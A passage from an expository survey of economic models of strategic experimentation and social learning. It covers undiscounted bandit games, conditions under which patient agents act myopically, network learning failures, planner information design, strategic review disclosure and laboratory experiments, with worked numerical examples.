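More patience lowers the stopping belief in all these models, which raises the question of whether enough patience would eliminate free-riding. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2019) studies the limit in which the discount rate falls to zero. Undiscounted payoffs over an endless future add up to an infinite total, so each player instead tries to minimise the total shortfall, over all time, from what they would earn if they knew the truth. A weak free signal about the risky action, of strength k₀, keeps arriving even when nobody explores, so everyone eventually learns the truth and the total shortfall stays finite.

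Consider a player whose belief is below the myopic threshold s/g. Not knowing the truth costs p(g − s) per unit of time on average, because the action is good with probability p and the player would then gain g − s by taking it. Exploring adds a cost of s − gp but speeds up learning. Timing doesn't matter to a player who doesn't discount, so the best choice is the one with the lowest shortfall per unit of learning. That means exploring when the ratio

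I = p(g − s) / (s − gp)

is greater than k₀ plus the total exploration by everyone else. Keller and Rady call I the incentive to experiment.

In the symmetric equilibrium, nobody explores when I is at most k₀, and every player devotes the whole resource to the risky action when I is at least k₀ + N − 1. In between, each player devotes a share (I − k₀)/(N − 1) to it. The same rule holds whether news arrives as Brownian motion, as occasional successes or as a mixture of the two. It also holds when the risky action has more than two possible qualities. Models with discounting have no such general solution, because the best choice also depends on the player's expected future earnings.

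With s = 1 and g = 2, I equals p/(1 − 2p). The table compares the limit for a very weak free signal with the discounted model of Keller, Rady and Cripps.

| μ | All exploration ends at | Two players both explore fully above | Ten players all explore fully above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0.492 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.480 |
| Limit as μ falls to 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.474 |

Patience lowers the belief at which exploration ends to zero, but it has much less effect on the belief at which everyone explores fully. Even with no discounting, ten players need almost as much confidence as myopic agents (0.5) before they all devote their whole resource to the risky action. At a belief of 0.2, each player devotes a third of their resource to it when there are two players, and less than 4 percent when there are ten. A planner would have every player devote their whole resource to it, because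 the expected loss from exploring at that belief is the same whoever does it and the whole group benefits from learning sooner.

The encouragement effect also vanishes in this limit, even with Brownian news, because players who don't discount gain nothing by getting others to explore sooner. Myopic agents don't respond to it either, because they don't value what others will find out later. The effect therefore requires agents who care about the future but prefer to get information sooner.

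## When does a patient agent act exactly like a myopic one?

In most of the models so far, patience matters because a patient agent will give up some immediate payoff for information when a myopic agent won't. Yet Migrow (2023), in *Strategic Observational Learning*, observes that most work on agents who act repeatedly and learn from one another's choices assumes myopia. The main reason is again convenience, because a patient agent must work out how its action today will change others' beliefs, and therefore what they later do and reveal.

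Assuming that agents are myopic is harmless if patient agents would make the same choices. They do when giving up some payoff today would teach them nothing extra, or too little to make up for the loss.

### When payoffs stay hidden

In the classic models that *Information Cascades and Social Learning* reviews, each agent acts only once. It has no later choice to improve, so its patience doesn't affect what it does.

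Agents who act repeatedly may still get no feedback. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, give the example of parents who decide each night whether to lay a baby on its back or its stomach. They can see what other parents do, but presumably get no direct sign of which position is safer. In models of this kind, agents have private signals about which action is better and see their neighbours' actions but not their own payoffs, so they learn nothing about an action by trying it. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, note that theorists commonly hide payoffs to remove the motive to explore.

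A patient agent then has a reason to give up current payoff only if doing so influences its neighbours. If it chooses a different action, they may change their beliefs, and their later actions may reveal more of what they know. This works only if the agent can see someone who responds, directly or through others, to what it does. Huang and colleagues also consider agents in a line, each of whom sees only agents earlier in the line. Nobody can influence the people they learn from, so everyone acts myopically, however patient they are.

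### Why pretending doesn't pay

Agents who watch each other can also act myopically however patient they are, as Migrow shows for two players with symmetric information. Suppose two farmers, Anya and Bo, each choose every season between deep and shallow ploughing, and the effect on the soil will show only after decades. Deep ploughing is worth x per season and shallow ploughing −x. Each farmer starts with one private signal, equal to x plus a random error, and sees the other's choices but can't share signals. x and both errors follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. A farmer who knew both signals would plough deep if their sum was positive and shallow if it was negative.

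In the first season, each farmer follows their own signal. If they choose the same method, both signals point the same way and neither has a reason to change. Suppose instead that Anya's signal is negative and Bo's is positive. Anya now knows the sign of Bo's signal but not its strength. She switches to deep ploughing if her own signal is only weakly negative, which with these numbers means above −0.84. Bo's cutoff is 0.84.

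Suppose Anya's signal is −1. A myopic Anya ploughs shallow again in the second season. A patient Anya might consider ploughing deep, to make Bo think that her signal is weaker than it is. What she could learn depends on Bo's signal:

- If it is below 0.84, Bo switches to shallow ploughing. Anya can then be sure that the sum is negative, whichever method she chose herself, and she has nothing more to learn.
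- If it is above 0.84, Bo ploughs deep again, and Anya would like to know whether his signal is above 1. If she had ploughed shallow, they would still disagree, and his next choices would tell her more. But since she ploughed deep, Bo concludes that her signal is above −0.84 and that the sum is positive. He ploughs deep from then on, whatever the strength of his signal, so she learns nothing more from him.

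Pretending therefore lowers Anya's payoff in the second season and can only reduce what she learns. She can't repair the damage by switching back later. In Migrow's analysis, Bo might respond to such a surprise by ignoring it and continuing as before, or by discarding his last conclusion and starting again from the new choice. In the second case, Anya ends up where honest play would have put her, but a season later.

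Migrow proves that myopic play is an equilibrium whenever information is symmetric, even if the two players differ in patience. It is also the only equilibrium in which players use symmetric cutoffs. It is an open question whether there are equilibria with more complicated strategies.

The argument fails without symmetry. Suppose the error in Bo's signal has a variance of 4, so his signal should get a quarter of the weight of Anya's. The second-season cutoffs become about −0.41 for Anya and 3.4 for Bo. If Anya's signal is −0.45 and Bo's is 3, both plough shallow in the second season and, if they are myopic, in every later season. But −0.45 plus a quarter of 3 is 0.3, so deep ploughing is better given both signals.

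A patient Anya can do better by ploughing deep in the second season. Her signal is close to her cutoff, so she gives up almost nothing. Bo would then think that her signal is between −0.41 and 0, and would return to deep ploughing if his own signal was strong enough. Anya would learn something that he would never have revealed if the two had agreed. Migrow proves that with asymmetric information and no final period, myopic play is never an equilibrium, even if the players are only slightly patient. With a fixed final period, it can be an equilibrium if the players are similar enough, because the useful information would arrive too late.

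### Confident agents act myopically

Anya and Bo each get one signal, whereas agents in Huang and colleagues' network model get a new private signal every period and also see their neighbours' past actions. Patient agents in that model may sacrifice payoff early on, but once they are confident enough, they act as myopic agents would.

The simplest case has two actions, one of which is right. The right one pays 1 per period and the wrong one pays 0. Take an agent that believes with probability p that a particular action is right. Choosing the other action costs 2p − 1 in expected payoff this period. At best, the agent would learn the truth immediately and raise its expected payoff in each later period from p to 1. All later periods together weigh D = δ/(1−δ) times as much as this one, so the agent certainly acts myopically if

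2p − 1 > D(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1/(2 − δ).

Huang and colleagues' general threshold is c/(c + 1 − δ), where c depends only on the payoffs. Here c is 1.

The next table shows this threshold for different levels of patience. The last two columns give the number of signals an agent needs to reach it from even odds with no help from neighbours. Signals for one action cancel signals for the other, so these are net numbers.

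| Patience δ | Acts myopically above a confidence of | Net signals needed, each right 9 times in 10 | Net signals needed, each right 6 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.909 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 4 | 18 |

The required confidence approaches certainty as patience grows. But if signals are accurate, even a very patient agent gets there quickly.

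Signals keep arriving, so every agent eventually becomes almost certain of the truth. Because there are finitely many agents, all of them act myopically for good after some finite time. That time depends on chance, and Huang and colleagues can't say how long the early phase lasts for patient agents. The result also requires each possible truth to have its own single best action. If two actions were equally good, even a nearly certain agent would lose almost nothing by choosing either one, so non-myopic choices could continue.

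Myopia is therefore a safe assumption for some questions about the long run. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how fast a network can learn in the long run, whatever its size and however patient its members. If each signal is right nine times in ten, a thousand agents who see only one another's actions learn no faster than ten who share their signals. The limit exists because if neighbours' actions became much more informative than an agent's own signals, the agent would follow them, and its actions would add no new information.

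*Social learning equilibria* (2012) shows more generally that, in a large class of social-learning games, long-run behaviour in any Nash equilibrium matches some equilibrium of a static model, whatever the discount factor. Any property shared by all the static equilibria therefore holds in the long run for both patient and myopic agents.

Patience can still affect which long-run outcome a group reaches. Mossel and colleagues give an example in which patient agents can learn less than myopic ones. Each agent gets a single signal at the start, and all links run in both directions. Each member of a large public is linked only to a king. The king is also linked to a small court and to a regent, who is linked to a larger bureaucracy.

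If everyone is myopic, the public's first choices reveal their signals to the king, and the whole network very probably learns the truth. If people are patient, there is an equilibrium in which every member of the public ignores their own signal for two rounds. Otherwise, the king would choose the same action forever, and they couldn't learn from him what the court and the bureaucracy know. The public's information is lost, so there is a fixed chance that the network fails to learn the truth, however large the public is. The example depends on the king's threat, but Mossel and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that he would have a reason to carry it out, and they suspect that he wouldn't.

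### Conforming to neighbours

If agents can see payoffs, a trial does produce information, but the pressure to conform can outweigh the value of that information. In *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023), one of two actions always pays 1 more than the other, but the better action changes at random times. Agents see the actions and payoffs of their close neighbours, and they get a conformity payoff for each neighbour who is choosing the same action.

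Most of the paper assumes myopia. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if all links are close ones, agents in the long run do little better than if they chose at random. Everyone settles on the same action, and nobody notices when the other one becomes better. Patient agents might solve this problem by exploring, so Acemoglu and colleagues also ask when patient agents would still not explore. They find that this is so if the discount factor is below

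(conformity payoff per neighbour × fewest neighbours) / (2 + conformity payoff per neighbour × most neighbours),

where "fewest" and "most" refer to the agents with the smallest and largest numbers of neighbours. (They write β for the discount factor and τ for the conformity payoff, but both letters have other meanings here.)

With two linked agents and a conformity payoff of 1, the bound on δ is 1/(2+1), or one third. The agent with most reason to explore thinks the two actions are equally likely to be the better one. If it does what its neighbour does, it expects 0.5 from the action and 1 from conforming. If it explores, it expects 0.5 today, but it learns which action is better and can earn at most 2 in each later period. The proof compares 1.5 with 0.5 + 2D, where D = δ/(1 − δ), so exploring can't be the better choice if D is below 0.5, that is, if δ is below one third.

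This bound is conservative because it ignores the conforming agent's later payoffs. That agent would also expect 1.5 in each later period, so the explorer gains at most 0.5 in each of those periods. With these payoffs included, exploring can't be worthwhile unless δ is above two thirds.

A higher conformity payoff raises the bound, but it also makes information less useful. If the payoff is above 1 in this pair, a myopic agent that knows the other action is better still prefers to match its neighbour, and both stay with their starting action forever. If no agent in a network can earn more than 1 in total by conforming, learning that another action is better can still change what agents do, but the formula never gives a bound above one third. The formula therefore justifies assuming myopia mainly for fairly impatient agents, or for groups too conformist to use what they would learn. Without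 a conformity payoff, the bound is zero and the theorem doesn't cover patient agents.

### Beliefs that favour waiting

Even agents who see payoffs and have no wish to conform may never explore, however patient they are. Whether they explore depends on their initial beliefs, and Fudenberg and He give examples of both outcomes.

In one of them, commuters choose each day between two roads. Road B always has a delay of 0.5. Road A has a delay of 1 with a probability equal to the share of commuters who use it, and otherwise has none. Newcomers don't know this and expect a delay on A three times in four. If their δ is below one third, the expected extra delay on the first trip outweighs anything they could gain later, so nobody ever tries A or learns that the empty road has no delays. But if δ is above about 0.995, every newcomer starts by trying A, and as δ approaches 1 the share of commuters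 on A approaches one half.

In another example, patience does not have this effect. An agent chooses repeatedly between options A and B, each of which can pay 0, 0.5 or 1. A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 1, but the agent initially assigns probability 0.9 to the pessimistic hypothesis that A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 0. It spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all other possibilities. Any payoff from A other than 0.5 would disprove the pessimistic hypothesis, so the agent can choose A and wait for such a payoff before it risks trying B.

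The agent always expects to do better by waiting than by trying B now. If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.5 by trying B, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it is false, the agent expects to wait two periods for a payoff that disproves it and loses at most 1 in each, so the expected loss from waiting is at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Patience doesn't change this comparison, because waiting only postpones the benefits of B by a few periods, and the loss from that delay stays limited however many later periods the agent cares about.

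But A always yields 0.5, so the wait never ends. Each payoff of 0.5 also makes the agent more pessimistic. After ten of them, its belief in the pessimistic hypothesis has risen from 0.9 to 0.998, and it chooses A forever. Even if A very rarely yielded something else, the agent could still be waiting for most of the periods it cares about.

The agent waits because it believes that A's payoffs are evidence about B. If it thought the two were unrelated, it would gain nothing by waiting. A lone farmer in the two-period model can't learn anything about the new seed by planting the old one, so enough patience always leads that farmer to explore.

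Fudenberg and He also construct a game in which two players wait for each other. Each can take a safe payoff of 0.4 or explore, which reveals the choice of a third player. That choice pays 1 to one of the two and 0 to the other, so at least one of them would get 0.5 or more on average by exploring. But each starts out pessimistic about their own chances and expects the other to explore soon, initially after an average of two rounds. In each round without exploration, they also see an earlier move by the third player that makes both more pessimistic. As a result, at every level of patience, there is a steady state in which neither ever explores.

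### When the assumption matters

A model can safely leave out patience when an agent would learn nothing by choosing an action that looks worse today. This is the case if payoffs stay hidden and the agent can't influence anyone it learns from. If payoffs stay hidden but agents respond to each other, whether patience matters early on depends on details such as symmetry, and myopia is a safer assumption about the long run than about early behaviour. If trying an action reveals its payoff, patience usually matters, unless differing from one's neighbours lowers payoffs too much or agents expect to learn as much by waiting.

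## Can a population of myopic agents learn which option is best?

When nobody explores for the sake of the future, people learn about the risky action only while it looks like the better choice today. They may still learn a great deal by accident. But once the shared belief falls below the myopic threshold, they stop trying the risky action, so no new evidence arrives that could raise the belief again.

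### How a few failures end all trials

Suppose the safe action pays 0, and a new seed pays 1 when it succeeds and -1 when it fails. A good seed succeeds 60 percent of the time and a bad one 40 percent, so a success is evidence that the seed is good, but not proof. The myopic threshold is 0.5. Farmers decide one after another, each sees every earlier result, and the first starts with a belief of 0.7 that the seed is good. Each success multiplies the odds that the seed is good by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

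| Farmer | Belief before planting | Harvest | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | fails | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.61 | succeeds | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | fails | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.61 | fails | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.51 | fails | 0.41 |

The sixth farmer plays safe, and so does everyone after. Trials end as soon as failures outnumber successes by three. If the seed is good and the line is endless, this happens with probability (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30 percent. Adding farmers to the end of the line doesn't help, because once trials have ended, none of them would plant the seed.

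### Who watches whom

Everyone in the village above sees everyone's results. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, let agents see only their own and their neighbours' results. They show that in a connected society, where a chain of observation links everyone to everyone else, all agents get the same payoff in the long run, because an agent whose neighbour kept doing better would notice and copy them. So when the actions have different payoffs, everyone ends up choosing the same one. In their working paper, they add that different choices are less likely to coexist in a more integrated society.

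Everyone can still agree on the wrong action. This can happen in a network with a "royal family", a small group whom everybody watches. Suppose four royal farmers watch one another and one ordinary farmer, while each ordinary farmer watches the four royals and the farmers on either side. The seed is the same as before, but everyone starts with a belief of 0.55 that it is good, and everyone plants it in the first season. If the seed is good, all four royal crops fail with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent. If they all fail, an ordinary farmer whose own crop and both neighbours' crops succeeded has seen three successes and four failures, so the farmer's belief falls to 0.45. Everyone else is at least as pessimistic. In a population of a million, the whole society would drop a good seed after one season despite about 600,000 good harvests.

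Mossel and colleagues find that learning can also fail on a version of the royal family network in their model of forward-looking agents.

Bala and Goyal identify a property that helps, local independence, which two agents have when they share no neighbours. If the royal family disappears and the farmers stand in a line, farmers three places apart see separate sets of results. Each of them has some chance of getting early results good enough to keep planting forever. In a long line, at least one almost certainly does, and because the society is connected, the others eventually follow.

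The conclusion also depends on starting beliefs, since nobody would plant if everyone began with a belief below 0.5. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on myopic learners, describes Bala and Goyal's assumptions about beliefs as strong and notes that the same assumptions would make myopic choice work well in its own model too.

Sadler finds a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. Networks that share information well reach a consensus sooner but are more prone to error, and outcomes are more volatile in dense or centralised networks.

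To see why in the village example, suppose ten villages each start with a belief of 0.7, and the seed is good. If they share all results as they arrive, they act as one village, and there is a 30 percent chance that they all drop the seed. If they never share, each has an independent 30 percent chance of dropping it, so seven villages keep it on average. Sharing gives the same average, but either all ten villages keep the seed or none do. They can do better than both by learning separately first and comparing results later, because the chance that all ten have dropped the seed by then is about 1 in 200,000.

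By the same logic, Sadler recommends introducing an innovation by focusing early recruitment on people who have no links to one another. Sadler also proposes "anti-seeding", or holding back central individuals. Becker (2020), in *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation*, agrees about central actors, finding that they speed up adoption but make a worse outcome more likely. Becker disagrees about density, finding that dense networks are both fast and optimal. The case against relying on central people is therefore stronger than the case against dense links.

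### Optimistic and pessimistic agents

Real customers don't all read reviews in the same way. Banihashem and colleagues allow for a wide range of myopic behaviour. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, see all earlier ratings of two products, choose one product once, and leave a rating of 0 or 1. Some starting reviews of each product already exist. A customer gives each product a score and picks the product with the higher one. The score can be any number within

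average rating ± √(η/n),

where n is the number of reviews and η measures how far customers may stray from the average. An unbiased customer uses the average itself, an optimist uses the top of the range, and a pessimist the bottom. Customers may also overweight recent reviews, favour one product, choose partly at random, or differ from one another.

Optimism can partly substitute for patience. Suppose η is 1, and one product averages 0.55 over 1,000 reviews while another averages 0.40 over 10. An unbiased customer picks the first. An optimist scores them at about 0.58 and 0.72 and picks the second, less-tested product. Later customers learn from that choice, even though the optimist wasn't exploring for anyone's benefit.

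The optimist's bonus shrinks as reviews accumulate, so bad luck can still make optimists give up on the better product. Suppose the second product is better but has an average of 0.35 after 30 reviews. Its score is then 0.53, and optimists abandon it as long as the first product's average stays at 0.55.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that for any mixture of these behaviours, the probability that no customer ever picks the better product is at least roughly e^(−cη), where c is a constant. This bound doesn't depend on the number of customers, so a larger population doesn't remove the risk. In a population of optimists, the risk does fall exponentially as optimism increases, as in the bound. But to make the risk negligible, optimism must grow with the logarithm of the number of customers, which is far more than a fixed human bias would provide.

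For unbiased customers and two products of similar quality, the guaranteed minimum risk of failure is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of starting reviews, so four times as many reviews only halve it. Pessimists do about as badly, however pessimistic they are. These results leave the constants unspecified, so we can't use them to estimate how often failure happens in practice. In simulations with 1,000 customers and success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, Banihashem and colleagues found significant rates of failure, which rose as customers became less optimistic.

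Even a small share of optimistic customers will produce enough reviews of the better product to convince the others to choose it. The losses before that happens grow as optimists become rarer.

Another of their results applies to unbiased customers who start with correct Bayesian beliefs. If these customers expect product 1 to succeed with probability 0.6 and product 2 with probability 0.5, then with probability at least 0.1, nobody ever tries product 2.

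The expected advantage of product 1 starts at 0.1. Under Bayes' rule, new information does not change this expectation on average, so it still averages 0.1 at the moment when somebody first tries product 2, or at the end if nobody does. Customers try product 2 only when the expected advantage of product 1 is zero or negative, so the positive average must come from cases in which nobody tries product 2. Since the advantage can never exceed 1, these must be at least a tenth of all cases. This holds even if reviews of one product are informative about the other.

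### More than one decision each

A customer who will shop again has a reason to explore, but only to improve their own later purchases. This small amount of foresight can change what a population learns.

The seed in the earlier example gains 1 when it succeeds and loses 0.5 when it fails. It succeeds half the time if it is good and never if it is bad. Farmers start with a belief of 0.6 that it is good, and they arrive one after another, each seeing all earlier results. If each farmer makes one decision, nobody plants, because the myopic threshold is 0.667. If each makes two decisions of equal weight, a farmer's first decision is the same as a lone explorer's with δ = 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.571. The first farmer then plants, and if that crop fails, nobody plants again. If the seed is good, giving each farmer two decisions therefore raises the chance of discovering this from zero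 to one half.

More decisions help further. With m decisions each, the threshold for a farmer's first decision is

1 / (1.5 + 0.25(m − 1)).

With ten decisions it is 0.267. The first farmer plants twice, and after two failures the belief is 0.273. The farmer then has too few seasons left to gain from a third trial and stops. The second farmer, with all ten seasons ahead, plants once. If that crop fails too, no one tries the seed again. A lone explorer with δ = 0.9 would also stop after three failures, so a good seed is again abandoned one time in eight.

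The threshold stays above zero however large m is, so a long enough run of failures always pushes the belief below it. The population still explores too little. For example, if a seed keeps failing, a million farmers with ten seasons each learn no more about it than the first two farmers do.

### Different tastes and slow news

The agents discussed so far all have the same preferences. Koh and Li (2025), in *Balanced Social Learning*, study customers with different tastes and find that these differences can keep both options in use without anyone accepting a lower payoff.

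In their model, each of two products is worth either 0 or 1 to everybody, and each customer also has a personal taste for each product. Customers arrive one at a time and buy whichever product has the higher sum of belief and taste. Each purchase produces news only about the product bought. If both products are good but the population has learned about only one, the outcome is inefficient because some customers would have preferred the other.

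Suppose tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and both beliefs start at 0.5. If the beliefs differ by more than 0.4, no customer's taste can make up the difference, and nobody buys the product with the lower belief. A single breakthrough that proves product 1 good raises its belief to 1, which is 0.5 above product 2's, so nobody ever buys product 2 again, even if it is just as good.

In another case, news arrives only as breakdowns. A bad product breaks down with probability b on each purchase, and a good one never does, so every purchase without a breakdown raises the belief a little. If b is 0.9, one trouble-free purchase of product 1 raises its belief to 0.91, and again no customer prefers product 2. If b is 0.05, the same purchase raises the belief only to 0.513, and about 47 percent of customers still prefer product 2. Both products stay in use, and if both are good, both beliefs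 can rise together. But learning is slower, taking 90 trouble-free purchases to reach a belief of 0.99, compared with two when b is 0.9.

Koh and Li prove that when everyone sees all past news, the probability of an efficient outcome approaches 1 under two conditions. First, starting beliefs and tastes must be balanced, so that some customers keep choosing each product as beliefs rise. Second, news must be slow, meaning that each piece moves beliefs very little and the random variation in beliefs about a good product is small compared with their upward trend.

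Rare breakdowns meet the second condition because belief in a good product can only rise. Vague reviews that are positive or negative almost at random do not meet it, because beliefs may drift apart by chance however little information each review carries. As breakdowns become rarer, the probability that learning fails falls at least exponentially fast, so news may not need to be extremely slow in practice.

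Faster learning helps a population that needs to find only one good option, but it can hurt one that needs to find several. The result requires customers' tastes to differ enough. In the example, if the initial belief about one product were more than 0.4 above the belief about the other, differences in taste would not help.

### Steering people through what they are told

In the models of Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) and Che and Hörner (2018), a patient planner controls what myopic agents know instead of paying them to explore. As Koh and Li describe these models, the planner observes what earlier agents did or experienced and gives each new agent a recommendation that the agent is willing to follow.

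A small example shows how a planner can make such recommendations credible. Take the seed from the previous example, with one decision per farmer, a belief of 0.6 and a myopic threshold of 0.667. Suppose the planner has privately run one trial, which had a 0.3 probability of success. If the trial failed, the planner's belief is now 0.43.

If the planner announces the result, the next farmer plants after a success and not after a failure. Suppose instead that the planner only says "plant" or "don't plant", and the farmer knows the rule behind the advice. The planner always recommends planting after a success, and recommends it 60 percent of the time after a failure. The probability that the farmer hears "plant" is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The probability that the seed is good and the farmer hears "plant" is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.48. A farmer who hears "plant" therefore believes the seed is good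 with probability 0.48/0.72, or 0.667, which is just enough to plant.

The planner gets its extra trials by recommending planting both when it knows that the seed is good and when it wants a trial, without telling farmers which. If it recommended planting more often after failures, farmers would stop following the advice. A farmer who follows it expects to do no better than with the safe action, so the benefit of the trial goes to later farmers. A planner that knew only what the farmers know could not change what they do.

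Temporarily withholding news can work as well as making recommendations. In Koh and Li's model, a planner that does this can get as close as it likes to efficiency, provided that each product would attract some customers at the start. The planner publishes nothing for a long time, then publishes all past news and keeps publishing news as it arrives.

Beliefs don't change during the silence, so customers keep choosing according to taste. If tastes for each product range from 0 to 0.4 and customers believe one product is 0.3 better, about 3 percent choose the less promising one. A thousand customers produce about 31 trials of it, whereas under full publicity a little good news about the favourite could have ended those trials. Koh and Li judge success by long-run outcomes, so their measure doesn't count what uninformed customers lose during the silence. If nobody would choose the less promising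 product at the start, silence produces no trials of it. The planner then has to lower people's opinion of the favourite, and because people know its policy, it can succeed only some of the time.

A planner can achieve less by choosing what to tell people when it needs their private knowledge. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, consider agents who each get a private signal, act once, and reveal only their action. They call learning efficient if the expected number of wrong choices is finite. For a broad class of signals, they show that if learning is inefficient without a planner, no disclosure policy can make it efficient. Agents given precise information about others ignore their own signals, so their actions reveal little, while agents given vague information reveal more but make more mistakes.

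The planner can solve this problem by subsidising the unpopular choice, which gives agents a reason to use their own signals. The planner must be ready to keep making substantial offers forever, so no finite budget could cover them all. But few people accept the offers, and Brandl and colleagues show that actual spending can be as small as the planner likes.

### Choosing for oneself, reporting for others

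All of these planners can see what happened to earlier agents. A review site has this information only if customers choose to post it. *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure* (Bénabou and Vellodi, 2025) models people who choose selfishly but then report with others in mind.

Three customers arrive in turn. Each decides whether to try a product at a known cost, considering only their own payoff. A customer who tries it may then get a chance to report the experience, and can either report truthfully or stay silent. In making that choice, they care only about later customers.

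Suppose the product costs 0.5, and its expected value equals the belief that it is good. The first customer has a slightly poor experience, which leaves that belief at 0.48. If the first customer reports it, the second won't buy, no further news arrives, and the third won't buy either. But the second customer would lose only 0.02 on average by buying. Suppose that purchase would move the belief to 0.68 or 0.28 with equal probability, and the second customer would report the result. The third customer could then buy if the belief rises to 0.68, for an average gain of 0.09 across the two outcomes. The first customer therefore prefers to say nothing, so that the second buys.

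In every equilibrium in which silence encourages a trial, Bénabou and Vellodi find that customers report good experiences, hide mildly bad ones and report those so bad that another trial isn't worth its cost. Reviews are therefore more extreme than experiences, and a missing review is bad news on average. Researchers have found both patterns on real platforms, though other motives could produce them too.

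Hiding a result leaves later customers with a belief that is too high, so they may buy when they shouldn't. Hiding also doesn't persuade the second customer to buy if nearly everyone can report easily, because the customer then treats silence as a sign of a bad experience. If hardly anyone can report, a mistaken belief is likely to go uncorrected, so the first customer is less willing to create one. Hiding is therefore most common when reporting is neither very easy nor very hard. A subsidy that makes reviewing easier can lead people to hide more results or, past a certain point, to hide fewer and explore less.

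The model has only three customers, and Bénabou and Vellodi acknowledge that longer horizons would complicate it, because early customers would also have to consider how their silence affects what later ones report. They also interpret the three customers as one person at three different times. This person is myopic when choosing but patient when deciding which experiences to remember, and forgets mild disappointments to stay willing to try again.

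## Do people look ahead when they explore?

Theorists usually assume either that agents ignore the future or that they weigh it correctly. People in laboratory experiments tend to do something in between. They run trials that a myopic agent would refuse, but when only one option is unknown, they usually give up on it sooner than a forward-looking agent would. The reason is harder to establish, because someone who won't try a new option may be short-sighted, pessimistic, afraid of losses or waiting for another person's result.

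### Four, eight or twelve dollars

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) ran a laboratory version of the two-period game. Fifty-two students played 20 rounds in changing pairs, making 2,080 choices in total. In each period, each player chose between a fixed sum and three draws from an urn of 100 red and blue balls. Every red ball drawn paid $5. Players did not know the share of red balls, which stayed the same for both periods of a round, and both players saw the results of any first-period draws.

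The fixed sum was $4, $8 or $12, and players knew their partner's sum as well as their own. An $8 player always had a $4 or a $12 partner.

A player who thinks every share of red balls is equally likely expects three draws to pay $7.50 on average. Whatever the partner does, a $4 player should draw and a $12 player should not. An $8 player who draws loses 50 cents on average in the first period, but may learn that the urn is a good one.

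Zero, one, two and three red balls are equally likely, and three more draws are then worth $3, $6, $9 and $12 respectively. An $8 player would draw again only after two or three red balls, so seeing three draws raises the expected second-period payoff from $8 to $9.25. The $1.25 gain is worth the 50 cents if nobody else will draw. If the partner draws, the $8 player gets the $1.25 without drawing, and drawing as well would add only about 14 cents.

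An $8 player should explore with a $12 partner and wait with a $4 partner. A myopic player would never explore, and a player who valued information but ignored the partner would always explore, so behavior across the two pairings distinguishes these mistakes.

| How the $8 player reasons | With a $12 partner | With a $4 partner |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and expects the partner to explore when it pays | Explores | Waits |
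| Myopic | Plays safe | Plays safe |
| Looks ahead but ignores the partner | Explores | Explores |
| Share who explored in the experiment | 47% | 22% |

In the first period, $8 players made the wrong choice 53.3 percent of the time with a $12 partner and 22.1 percent of the time with a $4 partner. The error rate was only 5.3 percent for $4 players and 2.1 percent for $12 players.

If every choice by an $8 player came from one of the three kinds of reasoning in the table, these figures would imply that about 53 percent of the choices were myopic, 22 percent ignored the partner and 25 percent took everything into account. But some choices were probably careless, since $8 players had little to lose. The wrong choice cost them 75 cents with a $12 partner and 36 cents with a $4 partner, out of about $17, and Boyce and colleagues paid out only one round in 20. The other players stood to lose more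 than $3.50 by choosing wrongly.

Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because players choosing at random would have explored equally often with both partners, and the difference between 47 and 22 percent is statistically significant. The most common individual error rate among $8 players with a $12 partner was 100 percent, which means many of them never explored in that position.

Boyce and colleagues also point out that when only one player in a pair explored, it was the one predicted by theory at least 96 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of strategic thinking, because the $12 players almost never explored and the $4 players almost always did. A lone explorer was therefore nearly certain to be the predicted one, however the $8 players reasoned.

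In the second period, players did use what they had seen. The share choosing the urn rose most, by 27 to 42 percentage points depending on the pairing, when the number of red balls reached the level that made drawing worthwhile. Players also tended to stick with their first choice. Those who had drawn in the first period were about 20 percentage points more likely to draw in the second, after controlling for the results. Of the $4 players who had seen too few red balls to justify drawing, 38 percent drew again.

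Both periods counted equally and were over within minutes, so ordinary impatience cannot explain why so many $8 players refused to explore. They may have failed to plan ahead, or they may have expected fewer than 50 red balls in 100. Boyce and colleagues did not tell them how the share of red balls was chosen. By the arithmetic above, an $8 player who expected 46, with about the same uncertainty, would be right to play safe with either partner.

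These figures come from the 2009 working paper, which concludes that players were somewhat myopic. The published version, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), also reports too little exploration and a significant strategic effect. But it attributes the lack of exploration to decision errors and somewhat pessimistic starting beliefs, not to attitudes to risk.

### When a partner's result is informative

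Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, removed the doubt about starting beliefs by telling players the odds. Their 100 participants each played six games based on the Keller–Rady–Cripps model, in groups of two or three. The safe action paid 10 points a second. The risky action was equally likely at the start to be good or bad. A good one paid 2,500 points at random moments, once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one paid nothing. A game could end at any moment and lasted 120 seconds on average, and this chance of ending replaced a discount rate.

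In half of the groups, the risky action was either good for every member or bad for every member. In the other half, it was good or bad for each member independently. All players saw their partners' choices and payoffs, but they could learn about their own risky action from a partner's results only in the first kind of group. Players in the second kind faced the same problem as someone playing alone.

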